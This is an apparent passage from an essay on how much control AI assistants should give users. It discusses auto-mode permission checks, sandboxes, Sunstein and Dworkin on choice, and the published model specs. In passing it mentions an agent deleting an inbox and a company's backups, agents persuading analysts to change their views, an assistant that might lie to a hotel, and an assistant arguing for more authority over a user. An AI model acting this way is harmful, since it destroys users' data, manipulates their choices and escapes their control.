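An assistant can avoid part of this trade-off by trying a different approach when an action is doubtful, instead of asking or going ahead. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude has to look for a safer way to finish the job. It turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total, so most false alarms lead to one more attempt instead of a question. Anthropic recommends auto mode for people who would otherwise turn off permission requests, but warns that it may be worse for anyone who reads every request carefully.

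Making mistakes harmless reduces both errors more reliably. Claude can edit files inside a project without asking, because programmers can review and reverse those edits. A sandbox, a closed environment where a program can't reach anything important, lets Claude take riskier actions without asking, though Anthropic notes that it takes effort to set up and maintain. A backup that the agent couldn't delete would have limited the damage at PocketOS. The traveller could give her assistant a card with a $500 limit, so that it could make small bookings without asking but not a ruinous one.

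A limit of this kind also works if the agent forgets its instructions. Yue asked for confirmation in conversation, so her request worked only if the agent remembered and obeyed it. If her email account had required her password to delete anything, her inbox would have stayed intact even if the agent had misunderstood her completely.

When an assistant has to ask several questions, it helps to group them. If the traveller sees five proposed bookings together, she is interrupted once instead of five times and is more likely to notice that two of them overlap.

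None of these measures prevents an assistant from steering a choice that the person believes she is making. According to 凤凰网, the researchers who ran the trial with analysts suggest that agents present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. They tested neither idea, and there is some reason to doubt the second, since many analysts in the trial who had already taken a side changed it when the agent disagreed. Presenting both cases seems more promising, but it gives people more to read, and they may skim that too.

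An agent could save this treatment for choices that change the result. Turner wants to know how the alternatives would change an analysis before he puts his name to it, and an agent can often run them itself. If every reasonable measure of productivity leads to the same recommendation, the analyst can safely leave the choice to the agent. If one measure supports extending the service and another supports ending it, the agent should show her both results before it argues for either. For the hotel, the traveller's assistant could tell her that the guesthouse is noisier and $40 cheaper and that her cousins will be having breakfast there, then let her choose.

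## Should an assistant always give people the control they ask for?

Suppose an assistant could tell exactly how much control the traveller wants over each decision. She wants to compare every flight herself, though fares are rising and she won't have a free evening until Saturday. She also wants the assistant to decide whether she should make peace with her brother before the wedding. Many people would have doubts about granting either request, even if the assistant understood her wishes perfectly.

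One view is that an assistant should always follow a person's wishes about which decisions to keep and which to delegate. Others might argue that it should sometimes hand back a decision the person wants to delegate, or try to persuade them to delegate one they want to keep.

### The right not to choose

If a decision belongs to someone, she can also decide who makes it. When a traveller tells her assistant to pick the hotel, she is exercising that right, and an assistant that insists she pick one herself is overruling her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this argument in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014). Paternalism usually means overriding people's wishes for their own good. An institution can do this by making people choose when they would rather not, which Sunstein calls "choice-requiring paternalism".

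In *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism*, Sunstein (2017) recommends "simplified active choosing", which asks people to choose but lets them take a default instead. For example, an assistant could show a traveller three hotels and say it will book the first unless she prefers another, whereas a booking form that won't continue until she picks one gives her no default.

In *Is more choice better than less?*, an essay first published in 1982, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued against a related assumption, that an extra option can't make anyone worse off. The reasoning behind the assumption, according to Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, is that people who don't want the option can ignore it and people who do want it gain from having it. One of Dworkin's objections is that once people are able to choose, others can hold them responsible for the result, even if they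 leave everything as it was.

Suppose the hotel has given the traveller's parents a room facing the car park, and a better one costs $90 more. If nobody mentions the better room, her parents have just been unlucky, but if the assistant asks whether to pay for it and she says no, she is responsible for leaving them with the car park view to save $90. The question takes three seconds to answer, but being asked still makes her worse off unless she wants to pay. In the earlier rule for asking, this burden would lower v, the value she places on making the choice.

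An assistant could take Dworkin's argument too far by hiding options to spare people's feelings, because it would be deciding what they get to consider. Hiding options is easier to justify if the traveller has said she only wants to hear about a room when something is wrong with it.

Sunstein thinks that whether to respect a person's wish not to choose depends largely on how much effort the decision takes and how much harm an error would do. This is much like weighing the burden of a question against the harm from a wrong guess. If the traveller asks an assistant that knows nothing about her allergies to choose a medical clinic, the possible error is serious enough to justify a question.

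The best objection to always respecting a wish to delegate is that some delegations are hard to reverse. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. Letting an assistant pick hotels is very different, since the traveller can change her mind tomorrow. Letting it sign a five-year lease is a little closer to Mill's case. She may also lose control of a decision gradually if the assistant makes it so often, and with so little notice, that she forgets it was hers to make. This objection doesn't refute Sunstein's position, but it suggests that an assistant should keep delegated decisions visible and easy to take back.

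### Handing a decision back

Some decisions matter to other people partly because of who makes them. The traveller's sister has asked her to choose a reading for the ceremony, and wants the traveller to choose it herself rather than leave it to the assistant. An employee facing dismissal can similarly expect his manager to have thought about the case. In the lending game described earlier, borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, so people do seem to care who decides.

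Another reason to hand a decision back is that the person wants to build a skill. The traveller might ask for help learning Italian before her trip, then one tired evening tell the assistant to do her exercises. Even if it does them perfectly, she will arrive knowing less Italian. The programmers who had AI help learned less about a software library, which suggests that this loss is real, though it matters only to people who want the skill.

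The hardest cases concern a person's own values. Someone deciding whether to change careers or forgive a brother can't rely only on her existing preferences, because the decision partly determines what she will care about later. An assistant that predicts her answer from years of email might choose what suited her in the past. If she had never forgiven anyone, for example, it would presumably advise her not to forgive her brother.

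This argument has limits, because people also form values by living with decisions they didn't make. A child may come to love the piano even though their parents chose it. People who have been torn between two options for months sometimes toss a coin and learn what they wanted from their disappointment at the result. An assistant's answer might help in the same way.

How paternalistic it is to hand a decision back depends on the assistant's reason. With the reading, the assistant is protecting the sister's interests, so Sunstein's objection doesn't apply. With the Italian exercises, it is serving a goal the traveller set for herself, which she can drop whenever she likes. But if it won't decide about her brother because it thinks the struggle would do her good, it is overriding her clear wish in order to benefit her, which is what Sunstein objects to.

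A better reason for the assistant to hesitate over the brother is that it doesn't know enough. It may have read a few of his emails, but it wasn't there for the quarrel and can't tell how much she misses him. It could admit this, as a sensible friend would, and then say which way it leans and why. That would give her advice without pretending to settle the matter.

It also matters whether the assistant objects or refuses. It can mention once that the sister may have wanted a personal choice, then choose a reading if the traveller still wants it to. If it asks "Are you sure?" every time the traveller delegates something, it is over-asking, even if it means well. Refusal is easier to defend when someone else would be harmed.

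### Arguing against keeping a decision

The flights present the opposite problem. Suppose the fare rises by $15 a day and the traveller's free evening is five days away. Keeping the decision for herself will cost her about $75, and the assistant could choose tonight using preferences she has already given. A good travel agent would tell her this, and an assistant probably should too.

Whether the assistant should go on to argue with her depends partly on whether a control premium is a mistake, which a good argument might correct, or a matter of taste, which there is little point in arguing against.

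The main evidence that wanting control is a taste rather than an error is that participants in the experiments knew the price, and some paid it even to choose between two options they valued equally. They ended up with less money, but so does someone who buys a $40 concert ticket, and we don't usually call that an error.

But people can know the price of something and still be wrong about what they are getting. Participants who guessed between coloured shapes overrated their own guesses, but this explained at most about a fifth of their control premium. The people who paid to choose between two identical lotteries were more clearly mistaken, if they believed that choosing would improve their luck.

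A reasonable premium for control may also become unreasonable when it is paid repeatedly. If choosing for herself costs the traveller $4 a booking and she makes 60 bookings a year, she gives up $240, and she may never notice because she never sees the total. The experiments measured the premium for single choices or short series, so they can't show whether people would accept the yearly cost.

Philosophers disagree about whether having a choice is valuable apart from what it brings. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson, 2020) sets out five conditions that should hold if choice has this kind of value. One is that a set of options offers some valuable freedom whenever rational people could disagree about which option is best, as they usually could about two hotels but not about $10 and $20. Gustafsson derives a paradox from the conditions, which is a problem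 for the common liberal view that freedom of choice is good for its own sake.

Even if he is right, the traveller isn't necessarily making a mistake. She can enjoy choosing a gift without believing that choice has special moral value, just as she can enjoy a window seat. The paradox is a bigger problem for anyone who wants assistants to return decisions to people because choosing is good in itself.

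The assistant can tell the traveller how much it will cost to make the flight decision herself, and see what she does. If she lets it book the flight, she probably hadn't realised the fare was rising. If she says she would still rather look on Saturday, the assistant should treat this as a preference and stop arguing. It could mention the total yearly cost at some point, but not at every booking.

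The assistant has two reasons to stop there. First, the trial with professional analysts found that agents are very persuasive, so a person who gives in after a long argument may not have changed her mind for good reasons. Second, the assistant is arguing for more authority for itself. It gains influence over her life if it talks her out of choosing her own flights, whereas it loses influence when it hands back the decision about the brother. We should be more suspicious of arguments that would increase the assistant's influence, even when it is right about the fare.

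An assistant can reasonably press a user harder to decide if the delay would hurt other people. For example, if she wants to wait until Saturday to choose, but she is also booking for eight relatives and the seats are running out, waiting affects them too.

### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and some of these instructions cover who should make a decision. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI uses "facilitating human agency" to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

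In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning about two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its users didn't foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment", which OpenAI says risks "paternalism or worse".

OpenAI's solution is for GPT to help people reflect. The Spec gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility, but it must not treat its prediction about what she will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". By the same reasoning, an assistant that is 95% sure which wedding gift the traveller would pick shouldn't treat that gift as already chosen.

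The angry email is a fairly easy case, because the user is acting in haste and a reminder is only a small interruption. It doesn't show what GPT should do when someone calmly wants to delegate a decision. Strengthening her ability to choose might mean handing the decision back, while being faithful to her intent would mean making it for her. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation of its approach, so presumably GPT should usually make the decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases.

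The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on character and judgment than on rules. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude needn't teach her. Anthropic makes an exception if she has said she wants to improve, as in the Italian exercises example, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

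The second exception gives Claude some room to doubt a person's wish to delegate even when she hasn't expressed any doubt herself. OpenAI also lets GPT raise such doubts, but it warns more explicitly against deciding what people really want. In practice the two models might behave much the same, since both companies want the model to voice concerns and then respect the person's decision in most matters affecting only her.

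Both companies also want models to ask about unclear requests, but not about everything. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all her files. OpenAI told models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when they are genuinely ambiguous.

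Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), Microsoft puts human control ahead of finishing a task, so a model must fail at the task rather than get around a rule.

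Control in this sense mainly means that people can limit and stop a system. An assistant could accept every shutdown order and still choose all of the traveller's hotels without asking, or ask her about every small detail. Microsoft's priority does matter when she has set a limit. If she has said "never pay without asking" and the last room is about to be taken while she is asleep, an assistant following the draft should presumably not book it.

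These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft's draft is meant to guide models from 2027.

### When the employer or the family disagrees

So far the traveller has been the only person giving instructions. If she travels for work, she may use an assistant that her employer pays for and that another business built on OpenAI's model. OpenAI calls such a business a developer, and Anthropic calls it an operator. OpenAI ranks everyone's instructions in a chain of command, and Mowshowitz found this ranking fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 version. The examples in the table are invented.

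| Level | Who sets it | Example on a business trip |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, and nobody can override it | Don't help anyone break the law |
| System | OpenAI, for particular products or users | Take extra care with users under 18 |
| Developer | The business that built the travel assistant | Book only hotels on the employer's list |
| User | The traveller | "Ask me before you book anything" |
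| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can override | Don't swear |

The hotel list seems fair, because the employer is paying and the traveller never had the right to choose any hotel she liked. But suppose the developer has told the assistant to complete bookings without confirmation, and the traveller asks it to check with her first. Under this ranking, unless the developer's instruction conflicts with something ranked higher, the assistant follows it and the traveller doesn't get to decide whether it checks with her.

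One reason OpenAI gives for trusting developers is that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". This argument works reasonably well for someone who can switch to another travel app, but less well for an employee whose employer chose the app and may like the restrictions.

OpenAI also acknowledges that users may not know about a developer's instructions, and that users and developers may have different goals. A developer might openly restrict the list of hotels, but it would be more troubling if it secretly told the assistant to talk up hotels that pay the developer a commission. OpenAI's highest-level commitments rule out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Anthropic lets operators restrict Claude but not turn it against users' basic interests. Even with these principles, it is hard to say when favourable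 wording becomes manipulation. At a minimum, the assistant could tell the traveller that it can't show her every hotel, so that she knows to look elsewhere.

Family members have claims too, even though they don't instruct the assistant. The traveller can delegate only the decisions that are hers to make, such as which room she stays in. The assistant should ask her cousin before accepting a speaking slot for him or giving his phone number to the caterer, even if she has already approved.

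People may also delegate to avoid knowing how something gets done. In the die-roll experiments, participants cheated far more when they could set a vague goal. If the traveller says "get my deposit back, I don't care how", the assistant could invent an illness and probably succeed. But it can respect her wish to stay out of the details without lying to the hotel. If the only way to recover the money is ethically doubtful, the assistant should tell her so, even though she didn't want to hear any more about it.

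### Who gains when people delegate more

If an AI company charges by how much work its model does, it earns more when each instruction leads to more work. This gives the company a reason to welcome delegation, but it isn't evidence that any company has trained its models to encourage it.

A company can also have the opposite incentive. If it charges a flat monthly fee, extra work by the assistant costs it money, so it might prefer that customers do more themselves. A company that earns commission on purchases would gain if its assistant made them quickly, without giving customers time to change their minds. Knowing how a company gets paid can therefore help people judge whether its assistant's advice about delegation is disinterested.

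Competition gives companies a reason to treat users well, but mostly in ways that users can notice. In Anthropic's market experiment, people with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. A customer who doesn't know that her assistant overpaid or steered her away from the guesthouse won't switch to a rival because of it. If the assistant listed the decisions it made for her and the main alternatives it rejected, she could at least compare them.

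Companies may also want to avoid blame, and a traveller who approved a booking has a weaker complaint when it goes wrong. A company with both interests would benefit most from an assistant that makes nearly all the choices and then asks the traveller to tap "approve".
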